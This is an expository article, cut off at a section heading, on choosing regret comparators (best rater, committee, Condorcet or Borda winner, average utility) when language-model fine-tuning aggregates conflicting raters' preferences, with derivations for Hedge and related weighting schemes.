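# What to Measure Regret Against When Aggregating Raters' Preferences

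## Regret, comparators and the problem of many raters

Regret measures the performance of a system that makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. It is the system's total loss minus the total loss that a chosen standard, called the comparator, would have had on the same decisions. The idea began in game theory and statistics and is now the central performance measure in online learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system must act on each case before it sees any feedback on it.

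Regret is also used in training language models, where the decisions concern people's preferences and the people disagree. If a system must turn a hundred conflicting opinions into one way of answering, its designers can compare it with several alternatives, including the most accurate of the hundred people, the answer that would win a vote among them, and the answer that would please them most on average. "Low regret" means something different under each comparison.

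### How a model comes to depend on many raters

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text and then adjust it to human judgements, a step known as preference fine-tuning. A rater (also called a labeler, annotator, worker, voter or expert) is a person who sees a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use many such choices to fit a reward model. This is a function that scores any answer to any prompt, fitted so that the answers raters picked tend to score higher. Developers then adjust the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the raters' choices. Both methods produce a policy, a rule that gives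 the probability of each answer to each prompt.

The aggregation rule is the procedure that combines many raters' opinions into one. It can be explicit, as when developers take a majority vote on each pair before training or compute a weighted average of the raters' reports. It can also be part of fitting the reward model, where it can go unnoticed. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that applies the mathematics of voting to model training, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual approach treats conflicting choices as noisy readings of one shared truth. They argue that when raters want different things, fitting a single reward is a collective decision as well as an estimate, in which the training objective settles the trade-offs between people.

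The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats annotators as differing in reliability, so it matters whom to query. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws on language research in which disagreement can come from an ambiguous question, a subjective reading or a plurality of values. A comparator that suits disagreement caused by unreliable raters may be a poor fit for disagreement from these other sources.

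### Loss, regret and no-regret

Suppose a system makes a decision $x_t$ in each round $t = 1, \dots, T$ and incurs a loss $\ell_t(x_t)$, which is larger for worse decisions. Commonly, each rater reports a probability that the first of two answers is better, and the system combines these reports into its own probability. It then receives an outcome, which is 1 if the first answer was better and 0 if it was not. The squared loss is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. A probability of 0.8 therefore gives a loss of 0.04 if the first answer was better and 0.64 if it was not.

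Different things can serve as the outcome. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) reweights raters by their accuracy, using the preferences that customers reveal once the model is in use. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) presents a later version of the same scheme that uses facts someone can check afterwards, such as whether a road was congested at 5:20.

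Now let $u$ be a comparator, some alternative way of deciding. The textbook definition, in the notation of Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, is

$$\text{Regret}_T(u) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u).$$

The first sum is the system's total loss, and the second is the total loss it would have had by following $u$ throughout. When the comparator is the best member of some set, "best" means the member with the lowest total loss after round $T$. The system didn't have that information while it was deciding.

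Orabona uses a guessing game to explain why regret subtracts a comparator's total loss from the player's. Each round, an opponent picks a number between 0 and 1, and the player's loss is the squared error of a guess. If the numbers are independent draws from one distribution, the best strategy in expectation is to guess the mean every round, and even then the expected loss per round equals the variance. A player's total loss therefore reflects both skill and the difficulty of the sequence, and subtracting the comparator's total removes the difficulty. In this case the mean is a fairly obvious comparator. Orabona then drops the assumption about where the numbers come from, and concedes that with arbitrary sequences it is no longer clear that the best single guess is a good competitor. He keeps it for most of the book because it is simple and still useful in many settings, so the choice is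 partly a matter of convenience. A later chapter takes up comparators that change over time.

According to Orabona, the statistician Leonard Savage introduced the quantity now called regret in 1951, but he disliked the word "regret", which seemed to him "charged with emotion". John Milnor appears to have suggested the name the same year, and James Hannan extended the idea to repeated games in 1957.

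A system is no-regret when its average regret per round goes to zero, or below it, as the rounds accumulate:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{\text{Regret}_T(u)}{T} \le 0 \quad \text{for every fixed } u \text{ in the comparison set.}$$

Whether the system catches up with its comparator depends on how fast total regret grows with the number of rounds, $T$. If total regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, average regret shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ and the system catches up. If it grows in proportion to $T$, a constant average gap remains however long the system runs. The limit of average regret can also be negative, because a system can outperform its comparator.

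Regret is harder to interpret when the losses change in response to what the system does. The second sum uses the losses that actually occurred, which might have been different had the system followed $u$. *Experts with Lower-Bounded Loss Feedback* (2020) repeats the common observation that regret has a much clearer meaning when an opponent fixes the losses in advance. That condition fails when raters adjust their reports to gain influence.

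### Hedge: matching the best of many without knowing which it is

It is not obvious that any system can be no-regret against the best of a hundred raters, since the best one is unknown until the end. A system that predictably follows one rater at a time cannot be no-regret in general. Orabona gives a counterexample with two raters. In each round, an opponent assigns loss 1 to the rater the system is about to follow and loss 0 to the other. After $T$ rounds, the system's total loss is $T$ and the better rater's is at most $T/2$, so the regret is at least $T/2$.

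The remedy is to spread the bet across the raters. *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) illustrates this with a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let his friends bet for him. He wants to end the season with about as much as if he had given all his money to the luckiest friend. The paper's algorithm, Hedge, works as follows for $N$ raters whose losses lie between 0 and 1.

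1. Give every rater the same starting weight, $1/N$.
2. In each round, allot each rater a share of the decision equal to that rater's weight divided by the total weight.
3. When the losses arrive, multiply rater $i$'s weight by $e^{-\eta \ell_{t,i}}$, where $\ell_{t,i}$ is the rater's loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, is a positive number set beforehand.

A rater's weight falls more after a larger loss and doesn't change after a loss of zero. These penalties multiply across rounds, so a rater who is a little worse in every round ends up with an exponentially smaller share of the total weight.

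The proof keeps track of the total weight of all raters. Write $L$ for Hedge's total loss and $L^*$ for that of the best rater. Whenever Hedge pays a lot, the raters holding most of the weight must have done badly, so the total shrinks. Adding up the rounds, the final total is at most $e^{-(1-e^{-\eta})L}$. It is also at least as large as the weight of the best rater alone, which is $\frac{1}{N}e^{-\eta L^*}$. Put the two together, take logarithms, and the result is

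$$L \le \frac{\eta L^* + \ln N}{1 - e^{-\eta}}.$$

Hedge cannot lose much without dragging down the total weight, and the best rater's surviving weight limits how far the total can fall.

A slightly different calculation, in the lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), leads to a form that is easier to read:

$$\text{expected regret} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2}.$$

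The first term is large when $\eta$ is small, because the weights move away from poor raters slowly, and the second is large when $\eta$ is large, because a few lucky rounds can shift the weights sharply. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{2 \ln N / T}$ balances the two terms and gives a regret bound of $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$. For 100 raters and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 303, or 0.03 per round. For a million rounds, with $\eta$ set for that length, it is about 0.003 per round. The bound grows slowly with the number of raters. Going from 100 raters to 10,000 raises it only from 303 to 429 for 10,000 rounds. No algorithm can improve on the order $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ in the worst case, a known result that *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) restates.

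The system can use the shares as probabilities to draw one rater at random and follow that rater, in which case the bound holds for the expected loss. If the raters report probabilities and the loss is squared, the system can instead average the reports, weighted by the shares. Squared loss is convex, so the loss of the averaged report never exceeds the weighted average of the raters' separate losses, and the bound still holds.

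All this assumes that the system learns every rater's loss in every round. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (Haghtalab, Noothigattu and Procaccia, 2017) treats voters as the experts and also considers the case where the system learns only the loss of the option it chose, as when a company builds one prototype and never finds out how the others would have sold. The regret bound is then of the order $\sqrt{TN\ln N}$, which for 100 voters is ten times as large as when every loss is known.

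### One system, several verdicts

A regret bound is a statement about the distance between a system and its comparator, and it leaves open where the comparator stands. If the best of a hundred raters forecasts no better than a coin, a system with zero regret may forecast no better than a coin either. The arithmetic is simple when two comparators $u$ and $v$ share the same loss:

$$\text{Regret}_T(u) - \text{Regret}_T(v) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(v) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u).$$

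The system's own loss no longer appears in the expression. If $u$ is better than $v$ by a constant amount per round, a system that only just keeps up with $v$ keeps falling further behind $u$. Comparators also often use different losses (prediction error for one, votes or satisfaction for another), so a system can be ahead on one measure and behind on another.

A small example shows how much the verdicts can differ. The same prompt arrives in every round and has three possible answers, A, B and C. Of the 100 raters, 51 rank the answers A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A. Each rater also has a utility for each answer, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the answer is worth to that rater.

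| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to each of the 51 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Utility to each of the 49 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Borda score | 0.51 | 0.745 | 0.245 |
| Average utility | 0.51 | 0.949 | 0.049 |

Suppose a system always answers A. Raters prefer A to B by 51 to 49, and A to C by the same margin. A is therefore the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Measured against this comparator, the system has zero regret in every round.

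The Borda score is the share of comparisons an answer wins against a randomly drawn opponent. B gets 49 per cent of the votes against A and all of them against C, so its score is 0.745. A gets 51 per cent against each, so its score is 0.51. The system therefore loses 0.235 per round by this measure. It loses more in average utility, where B is worth 0.949 to the population and A is worth 0.51, a loss of 0.439 per round and 439 after a thousand rounds. Both cumulative losses grow in proportion to $T$, so the system fails to be no-regret by either measure. The 49 per cent who prefer B to A get nothing in any round, though B would give them 1 and everyone else 0.9.

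A system that always answers B has zero regret on the Borda score and on average utility, but it loses the vote against A, falling 0.01 short of half the votes each round. This shortfall is small but constant, so the system is not no-regret against the Condorcet winner. The 0.01 can't be compared directly with the 0.439, because the first is a share of votes and the second is an amount of utility.

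A system that can tell the two camps apart can instead answer A to the 51 and B to the 49, which gives everyone 1. Its regret against the best single answer is then −0.051 per round. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a starker case. There are two equally common types of user, and each wants only the answer that is useless to the other. Every fixed policy averages 0.5, while a policy that adapts to the user averages 1.

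Votes also determine Borda scores but not average utility. Suppose the rankings stay the same, but the 51 value A, B and C at 1, 0.1 and 0, while the 49 have weak preferences and value them at 0, 0.2 and 0.1. If raters always pick the answer they value more, every vote and every Borda score stays the same. Average utility is now 0.51 for A and 0.149 for B, so always answering A has zero regret on that measure too. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that identical data from pairwise comparisons can come from populations in which different answers do the most good.

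The example has not used the best fixed rater in hindsight because it contains no outcomes, and without them no rater in either camp has a loss. Someone would first have to decide which event counts as the right answer, perhaps a customer's choice or a fact checked later.

### The comparators and what they require

Comparators built from raters need outcomes to score the reports against. The simplest is a single rater. *Achieving All with No Parameters* (2015) extends the comparison to any fixed weighting of the experts, and to a competitor that changes over time. Comparators built from answers need votes or utilities instead of outcomes. A Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other by majority vote, may not exist, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A von Neumann winner, a lottery over answers that no single answer beats on average, always exists. For average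 utility, researchers often use a worst-case ratio, called distortion, instead of a difference.

| Comparator | What it holds fixed | What data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed rater in hindsight | One rater, followed in every round | All raters' reports, and an outcome for each round |
| Best fixed weighting of raters | One set of weights on the reports | The same reports and outcomes |
| Best changing sequence of raters | A limit on how often the rater changes | The same, in order of time |
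| Policy with the highest average utility | One policy for everyone | How much each person values each answer; votes reveal only part of this |
| Condorcet winner | One answer per prompt, if a winner exists | The majority's choice on every pair of answers |
| Best Borda score | One answer per prompt, and the pool of opponents | The share of votes on every pair |
| Von Neumann winner | One lottery per prompt | The share of votes on every pair |
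| Best policy for the worst-off group | One policy, and a list of groups | Group membership, and how much each group values each answer |
| Each group's own best lottery | One lottery per group | Utilities by group for the exact gap; for the worst-case bound of Brodkey and colleagues, group membership and one comparison per user |
| Each rater's own best outcome | Nothing shared between raters | Each rater's favourite answer, and its value to that rater |

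## The best single rater in hindsight

Measuring a system against its most accurate rater makes sense when questions have right answers and some raters know them better than others. For example, a traffic service that asks a hundred drivers whether a road is congested would like to do as well as the driver who turns out to be right most often. The service can't know at the start which driver that will be, and its regret against the best fixed rater is the extra loss that results.

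### Why follow one rater?

Raters seem to differ in accuracy. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates raters' reliability in MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared 10,461 pairs of model answers. Each label is "first better", "second better" or "tie", and a rater's reliability score is the estimated chance of giving the true label, averaged over the three possible true labels. Someone who ignored the answers would score one third. The mean score was 0.646, and most raters fell between 0.5 and 0.8. A few scored below 0.4, which Huang and colleagues attribute to those raters having labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. In a second dataset, HelpSteer2, the scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. This is weaker evidence because HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so each score belongs to a position in the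 lists of annotations rather than to a person.

Knowing which raters are reliable also helped in training, though not for every model. With reliability estimates, direct preference optimization on MultiPref raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. When Huang and colleagues removed the reliability estimates and weighted pairs only by how far raters agreed, the win rate was 42.5 per cent. A Qwen model trained the same way with reliability estimates fell from 78.2 to 77.1 per cent.

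These estimates depend on a model of the raters. Huang and colleagues assume that every pair has one true preference and that each rater errs at fixed rates. They infer the truth from the raters' own labels, so a rater who is right when most others are wrong can look unreliable.

Regret against the best rater needs no such model, because it belongs to prediction with expert advice, a framework that places no restrictions on how the data arise (*Online prediction of ovarian cancer*, 2009). *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) requires average regret to approach zero even against an adversary who chooses each round's losses after seeing all the system's earlier decisions. The comparator is still well defined if raters copy each other, drift or share a bias.

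Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, tested the approach on bookmakers' odds, which they converted into probabilities. They used eight bookmakers for 6,473 English football matches and four for 10,087 tennis matches. After every match, their algorithm lowers each bookmaker's weight according to how large that bookmaker's error was. In both sports, the algorithm's total loss stayed close to that of the best bookmaker so far, even though some bookmakers forecast poorly and, in football, the best bookmaker kept changing.

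However, this benchmark is limited because it uses the same rater for every prompt. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* observes that the same annotator can be highly reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. If one driver knows the north of a city and another knows the south, a system with zero regret against the best fixed driver may still choose bad routes in half the city.

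### Three stages of a round

Hao and Duan brought this comparator to language-model training in 2024. Each round of their system has three stages.

1. **Feedback.** The system draws $m$ prompts with two candidate answers each and shows them to all $N$ raters. Rater $i$ reports a probability $x_{t,i,j}$ that the first answer to prompt $j$ is better. The report may differ from the rater's actual belief, $b_{t,i,j}$.
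2. **Aggregation and training.** The system takes a weighted average of the reports,
$$\bar{x}_{t,j} = \frac{\sum_i w_{t,i}\, x_{t,i,j}}{\sum_i w_{t,i}},$$
and fine-tunes the language model on these averages by direct preference optimization. Every rater starts with weight 1.
3. **Reweighting.** The system learns the outcome $y_{t,j}$, which is a customer's preference in the 2024 paper and a checkable fact in the 2026 one. Each rater's loss for the round is the average squared error, $\ell_{t,i} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j (x_{t,i,j} - y_{t,j})^2$, and the new weight is
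$$w_{t+1,i} = w_{t,i}\,(1 - \alpha\, \ell_{t,i}).$$

The step size $\alpha$ controls how much weight raters lose for their errors. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a rater who reports 0.8 on a prompt keeps 99.6 per cent of their weight if the first answer was better and 93.6 per cent if it wasn't. Weights never rise, but only their ratios affect the average, so a rater gains influence by losing weight more slowly than the others.

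For small $\alpha$ this is almost the same as Hedge, since $1 - \alpha\ell$ is close to $e^{-\alpha\ell}$. Hao and Duan chose the linear version because it makes honest reporting the best strategy for raters who want as much weight as possible. *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice* had already introduced a forecaster for this kind of problem that doesn't use exponential weights.

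The regret is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}(\bar{x}_{t,j} - y_{t,j})^2 \;-\; \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}(b_{t,i,j} - y_{t,j})^2.$$

The first sum uses the raters' reports, and the second uses their beliefs. If an aggregation rule gives its most accurate rater a reason to exaggerate, the benchmark stays the same, and any harm the exaggeration does to the system's performance counts toward its regret. When raters are honest, their reports match their beliefs.

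Both sums concern only the training labels. A system with low regret has labels about as accurate as its best rater's, but the formula doesn't measure how accurate the model's answers are after fine-tuning on those labels.

### Deriving the bound

Hao and Duan prove that, with honest raters, regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. Like the proof for Hedge, theirs tracks the raters' total weight $W_t$, which starts at $N$. Let $L^*$ be the best rater's total loss, and let $\bar{\ell}_t$ be the weighted average of the raters' losses in round $t$.

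The final total must be at least as large as the best rater's own weight, which is a product of factors $1 - \alpha\ell$, one for each round. For $x$ between 0 and ½, $\ln(1-x) \ge -x - x^2$. No loss exceeds 1, so as long as $\alpha$ is below ½,

$$\ln\frac{W_{T+1}}{W_1} \;\ge\; -\alpha L^* - \alpha^2 T - \ln N.$$

In the other direction, each round multiplies the total weight by $1 - \alpha\bar{\ell}_t$. Hao and Duan use Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for averages of exponentials, to show that the logarithm of this factor is at most $-\alpha\bar{\ell}_t + \alpha^2/8$. Adding up the rounds gives

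$$\ln\frac{W_{T+1}}{W_1} \;\le\; -\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar{\ell}_t + \frac{\alpha^2 T}{8}.$$

The lower bound can't exceed the upper one. Put them together, rearrange and divide by $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar{\ell}_t - L^* \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\alpha} + \frac{9\alpha T}{8}.$$

The left side still contains the average of the raters' losses, whereas regret depends on the loss of the averaged report. As with Hedge, convexity keeps the second from exceeding the first, so the bound holds for regret as well. The right side is smallest when its two terms are equal, which happens at

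$$\alpha = \frac{2}{3}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{T}}, \qquad\text{giving}\qquad R(T) \le 3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

For 100 raters and 10,000 rounds, this is 455, or about 0.046 per round. Since $\ln(1-z)\le -z$, the term $\alpha^2T/8$ is unnecessary, and without it the same argument gives the slightly better bound $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$, or 429.

Ten thousand rounds is a long time, though. Hao and Duan give a weekly update as an example of a round, which makes 52 rounds a year. With 100 raters, the bound after a year is 0.63 per round, while a system that ignored its raters and always reported 0.5 would lose only 0.25 per round. The bound doesn't drop below 0.25 until round 332, after more than six years. Actual regret could be far smaller, since the bound covers the worst case, but the theorem guarantees very little for the first few years.

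The comparator doesn't cause this. The lower limit of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ applies to arbitrary losses between 0 and 1, and squared loss allows smaller regret because it is curved. Vovk and Zhdanov prove that their algorithm never falls more than $\ln N$ behind the best of $N$ forecasters, however long the game lasts, and that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller constant. They sum squared errors over every possible result, which for two results doubles the loss used here. In Hao and Duan's units, with one prompt per round, the bound on their algorithm's regret is therefore $\frac{1}{2}\ln N$. For 100 raters that is 2.3 in total, or 0.044 per round after one year.

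Vovk and Zhdanov use exponential weights, but Hao and Duan show that a rater can gain by exaggerating under this method. The smaller bound limits regret against what raters report, which may be worse than what they believe.

### Newcomers and faulty checks

The 2026 paper adds two results for less tidy conditions. One concerns a rater who joins late, with weight $w_{\text{new}}$, and competes with an established rater whose weight $w_{\text{old}}$ is larger. If the newcomer's expected loss is lower by at least $\Delta$ in every round, the newcomer overtakes in expected weight within about

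$$\frac{\ln(w_{\text{old}}/w_{\text{new}})}{\alpha\Delta}$$

rounds. The logarithm keeps a large head start from mattering too much, and Hao and Duan conclude that the system adapts quickly. But $\alpha$ is small when $T$ is large. In the example with 100 raters and 10,000 rounds, it is about 0.02. A newcomer with a tenth of the incumbent's weight and an advantage of 0.1 in squared loss could need 1,140 rounds. With an advantage of 0.01, the limit is longer than the whole run.

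The other result allows for mistakes in the outcomes, such as a faulty traffic sensor. Suppose the recorded outcome is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, independently across prompts and of what raters report. One wrong outcome changes a squared loss by at most 1, so each of the two sums in the regret formula shifts by at most $\epsilon T$ in expectation. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \le 3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}} + 2\epsilon T.$$

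The last term grows in proportion to $T$, so this is no longer a no-regret guarantee. If 5 per cent of outcomes are wrong, it permits a permanent shortfall of 0.1 per round, as large as the newcomer's advantage in the example above. The guarantee also depends heavily on the independence assumption. A broken sensor tends to stay broken, and its errors then favour whichever raters happen to agree with them.

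### Does averaging really have linear regret?

Hao and Duan's main criticism of ordinary practice in the 2024 paper was that giving every rater equal weight leads to regret proportional to $T$, the number of rounds. They prove this by constructing a case in which one rater reports the outcome with certainty in every round and so has zero loss. The other raters are so far off that the plain average has a squared error between ½ and 1 on every prompt. After $T$ rounds, averaging therefore has a regret of at least $T/2$ relative to the best rater.

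With 100 raters, this construction requires the other 99 to give the right answer an average probability below 0.29 on every prompt, which is worse than tossing coins. An error of ½ is impossible with three raters or fewer, although the proof would also work with a smaller constant. The construction proves that averaging is not no-regret in the worst case, but it is not evidence about real raters. Huang and colleagues estimate that most of them do better than chance.

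A simple identity shows what decides the matter in practice. For a single prompt,

$$(\bar{x} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2.$$

The loss of the plain average equals the average rater's loss minus the spread of the reports. Averaging therefore beats the best rater whenever the spread, summed over the rounds, exceeds the gap in total loss between the average rater and the best one. For example, if the correct value is always 1 and three raters take turns being wrong, two report 0.9 in each round and the third reports 0.3. Each rater loses 0.17 per round in the long run, while the average report is always 0.7, which loses 0.09. Total regret against the best rater therefore falls by about 0.08 per round.

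Averaging can still have linear regret, because a steady shortfall of even 0.001 per round is enough. If raters share the same mistakes, the spread is small and a clearly better rater will stay ahead of the average permanently. For a given group of raters, someone would have to measure the size and sign of the gap between the average and the best rater.

In the 2026 paper, averaging is no longer among the baselines. Hao and Duan instead criticise three other rules.

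- **Expectation–maximization (EM)** alternates between guessing the outcomes from the raters' reports and rescoring the raters against those guesses. Hao and Duan construct a case in which one rater is always right, all the others always report the opposite, and EM sides with the majority.
- **The median** takes the middle report. The counterexample is similar: one perfect rater, and a middle report that is always far off.
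- **Hedge** gets a different treatment. Hao and Duan prove that raters can gain by misreporting, but not that its regret is linear. With honest reports, Hedge is no-regret.

The comparison with EM isn't quite even, because Hao and Duan's system checks every report against the outcomes, which EM doesn't use. Huang and colleagues also use EM to score their raters, so a wrong majority could distort their scores too.

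### Tests on simulated raters

In their 2024 simulations, Hao and Duan used Reddit posts as prompts for a summarizing task but generated both the raters' preferences and the outcomes at random. Average regret fell towards zero under their update and stayed level under averaging and the median.

The 2026 tests used five raters built to give reports at set distances from the outcome. The first rater's reports are never more than 0.1 away. The second's are between 0.45 and 0.55 away, which makes them about as useful as a coin flip. The other three are further off, at up to 0.85, so they consistently favour the wrong answer. After 500 rounds of 20 prompts, the system had put more than 0.9 of the total weight on the first rater.

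With raters like these, finding the best one was almost certain. At the step size from the theorem, the second rater's weight should end up at roughly a thousandth of the first's. If two raters had losses of 0.20 and 0.21, the worse one would still have more than three quarters of the better one's weight after 500 rounds. This would add little regret, because the two raters' losses are nearly equal. But it means that regret can be low even when the weights don't clearly identify the best rater, and identifying that rater is likely to be harder with people than in the simulation.

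With 50 raters, average regret again fell under Hao and Duan's update but not under EM, Hedge or the median. The update took longer to reduce regret in larger groups.

Asking every rater in every round is expensive, so Hao and Duan also designed a version that asks only one. It picks a rater at random, with probability proportional to the raters' weights, and uses that rater's report as the label. It then updates only that rater's weight, dividing the penalty by the probability of picking them to compensate for how seldom some raters are picked. Each weight also has a floor, $\beta$, so that no rater is dropped. In a run of 2,500 rounds with the same five kinds of rater, the probability of choosing the best one rose to nearly 0.8.

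Hao and Duan state a regret bound of $2\sqrt{7NT\ln N}$ for this version, but the proof has a gap. One step replaces $1/N$ with $2\beta/N$, which is valid only if $\beta$ is at least ½, and the theorem sets $\beta$ to a value that shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. The gap matters in practice because the part of a weight above the floor keeps shrinking for any rater who makes mistakes, including the best one. In a long enough run, all the weights settle near the floor and the system chooses almost at random. With five raters and a best rater whose loss is 0.1 per round, the best rater's share after 100,000 rounds would be about 0.23, compared with 0.2 if the system chose uniformly at random. The simulation avoids the problem because its best rater is almost perfect and the run is short.

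### Fine-tuning GPT-2 on radio signals

The 2026 paper also includes a test with a real language model. The task is spectrum sensing, or working out whether a radio channel is busy or idle. The data come from five software-defined radios and cover about 500,000 transmissions over four channels. Devices act as the raters, using their own measurements to estimate whether each channel is in use, and some are noisier and more biased than others. Hao and Duan combined these estimates under several aggregation rules and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on each set of labels. The test ran for 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples.

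One of the baselines is a weighted-majority scheme from *Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025). Another is a Bayesian method that keeps a running estimate of each rater's accuracy. The win rates below are for the case where all raters were heard in every round.

| Aggregation rule | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Hao and Duan's update | Highest |
| Median | Best of the baselines, but well below Hao and Duan's update |
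| EM | Lower than the median |
| Hedge | Lower than the median |
| Liu and Etesami's weighted majority | Close to EM and Hedge |
| Bayesian accuracy estimate | Close to EM and Hedge |

Hao and Duan's update also performed best with larger versions of GPT-2. It still beat the median with 15 and 25 raters, but by a smaller margin, because 20 rounds is little time to sort through more raters. When the system received feedback from only one rater per round, every win rate dropped, but theirs was still the highest.

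The win rate here is the share of test prompts that the fine-tuned model gets right and the original GPT-2 gets wrong. It doesn't subtract the prompts that only the original gets right, so a high win rate doesn't necessarily mean a large gain in accuracy.

It is also hard to tell how much of the lead comes from tracking the best rater. Hao and Duan attribute the poor results of EM, Hedge, the weighted majority and the Bayesian method to raters who misreport under those rules. They assume that their own system receives honest reports, so the test combines the effects of better weights and better data. Twenty rounds also leave little time for the weights to separate. With five raters and the theorem's step size, a rater whose loss is 0.25 higher than a perfect rater's would still have about a quarter of the perfect rater's weight at the end.

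### A committee instead of a single rater

Liu and Etesami's scheme has a different comparator from Hao and Duan's. They object that algorithms built to match the best single expert can miss what a group achieves together, and they measure regret against the best weighted committee:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[P_{\text{maj}}(\theta^*) - P_{\text{maj}}(\theta_t)\Big].$$

Here $P_{\text{maj}}(\theta)$ is the probability that a majority vote with weights $\theta$ gives the right answer, $\theta^*$ is the best set of weights, and $\theta_t$ is the set used in round $t$. A committee can put all its weight on one member, so the best committee is at least as accurate as the best individual.

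A majority vote can be strictly better than the best single rater. Suppose three raters err independently and are right 80, 70 and 70 per cent of the time. Their majority vote is right 82.6 per cent of the time. A system that only matched the best rater would have zero regret by a standard like Hao and Duan's, but would average 0.026 fewer correct answers per round than the majority vote.

The advantage depends on whether the raters' errors are independent. If all three raters are wrong about the same prompts, a vote among them adds nothing. Liu and Etesami assume independence in their formula for a committee's accuracy. To find the best weights, they must also consider every combination of right and wrong experts. The number of combinations doubles with each new expert, so they work with groups of about 20 at most. In every round, their algorithm recomputes the weights from optimistic estimates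 of each expert's accuracy, and its regret is of order $\sqrt{NT\log T}$.

Their experts were language models answering questions with known answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best weighted committee of nine models was 92.7 per cent accurate, and the algorithm reached that accuracy within 10,000 rounds. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the best equal-vote committee used only three of the five models and was 81 per cent accurate.

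A language model in such a committee gains nothing by misreporting its answers, and Liu and Etesami didn't design their scheme for experts who would. Hao and Duan tested it on raters who misreport to gain influence. Its low win rate in that test is a reason to worry about strategic raters, but only weak evidence against using the committee as a standard for measuring regret.

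## Matching the best voter while keeping a voting rule

A group that already decides by vote may want to do as well as its most accurate member without giving up its voting rule. Haghtalab and colleagues asked when this is possible. The raters in their setting are voters, who submit rankings instead of probabilities. The voting rule is fixed, so a designer can change only how much each person's vote counts. In one of their examples, a team of engineers repeatedly chooses which prototype to develop. Each engineer's vote would count more after they backed a success and less after they backed a failure.

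### A voter's loss

In each round, $N$ voters rank a set of options, which can change between rounds. Each option has a loss between 0 and 1. The voting rule $f$ takes the rankings and the voters' weights and returns either a single winner or a lottery over the options.

A voter's own loss is what would have happened if everyone had voted the same way as that voter. To find it, give all the weight to that voter's ranking, apply the rule, and take the expected loss of the option it selects. Write $L_t(w)$ for the expected loss in round $t$ under weights $w$, and $e_i$ for the weights that give everything to voter $i$. The regret is then

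$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(w_t) - \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(e_i).$$

The voting rule complicates the usual problem of competing with the best expert, because a small change in the voters' weights can cause a large change in the loss. Suppose there are two options, $a$ with loss 0 and $b$ with loss 1, and $a$ wins if its supporters hold more than half the weight. The loss is 0 if they hold 50.1 per cent and 1 if they hold 49.9 per cent. Under Hedge, which can follow one voter drawn according to the weights, the same change would move the expected loss only from 0.499 to 0.501.

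The jump breaks the standard proof, which requires the system's loss to be no larger than the weighted average of the voters' losses. When $a$'s supporters hold 49.9 per cent of the weight, that average is 0.501 but the system's loss is 1. Hao and Duan's scheme avoids the problem because it outputs a weighted average of probabilities, and the squared loss of an average changes smoothly with the weights. If developers rounded each average to a verdict such as "first answer is better" and scored the verdict, the jump would return.

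Majority voting with weights still has a guarantee, but a weaker one. In the version that *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) describes, each mistake multiplies a voter's weight by $1-\varepsilon$. If the best voter makes $M^*$ mistakes, the weighted majority makes at most

$$2(1+\varepsilon)M^* + \frac{2\ln N}{\varepsilon}.$$

The factor of 2 appears because the system makes a whole mistake even when the voters who are wrong hold only just over half the weight, so the voters' weighted average error in that round may be only about half a mistake. With 100 voters, one of whom is never wrong, setting $\varepsilon = \frac{1}{2}$ limits the system to 18 mistakes, however long it runs. But if the best voter is wrong in 1,000 of 10,000 rounds, even the best choice of $\varepsilon$ allows about 2,270 mistakes.

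### Drawing one voter at random

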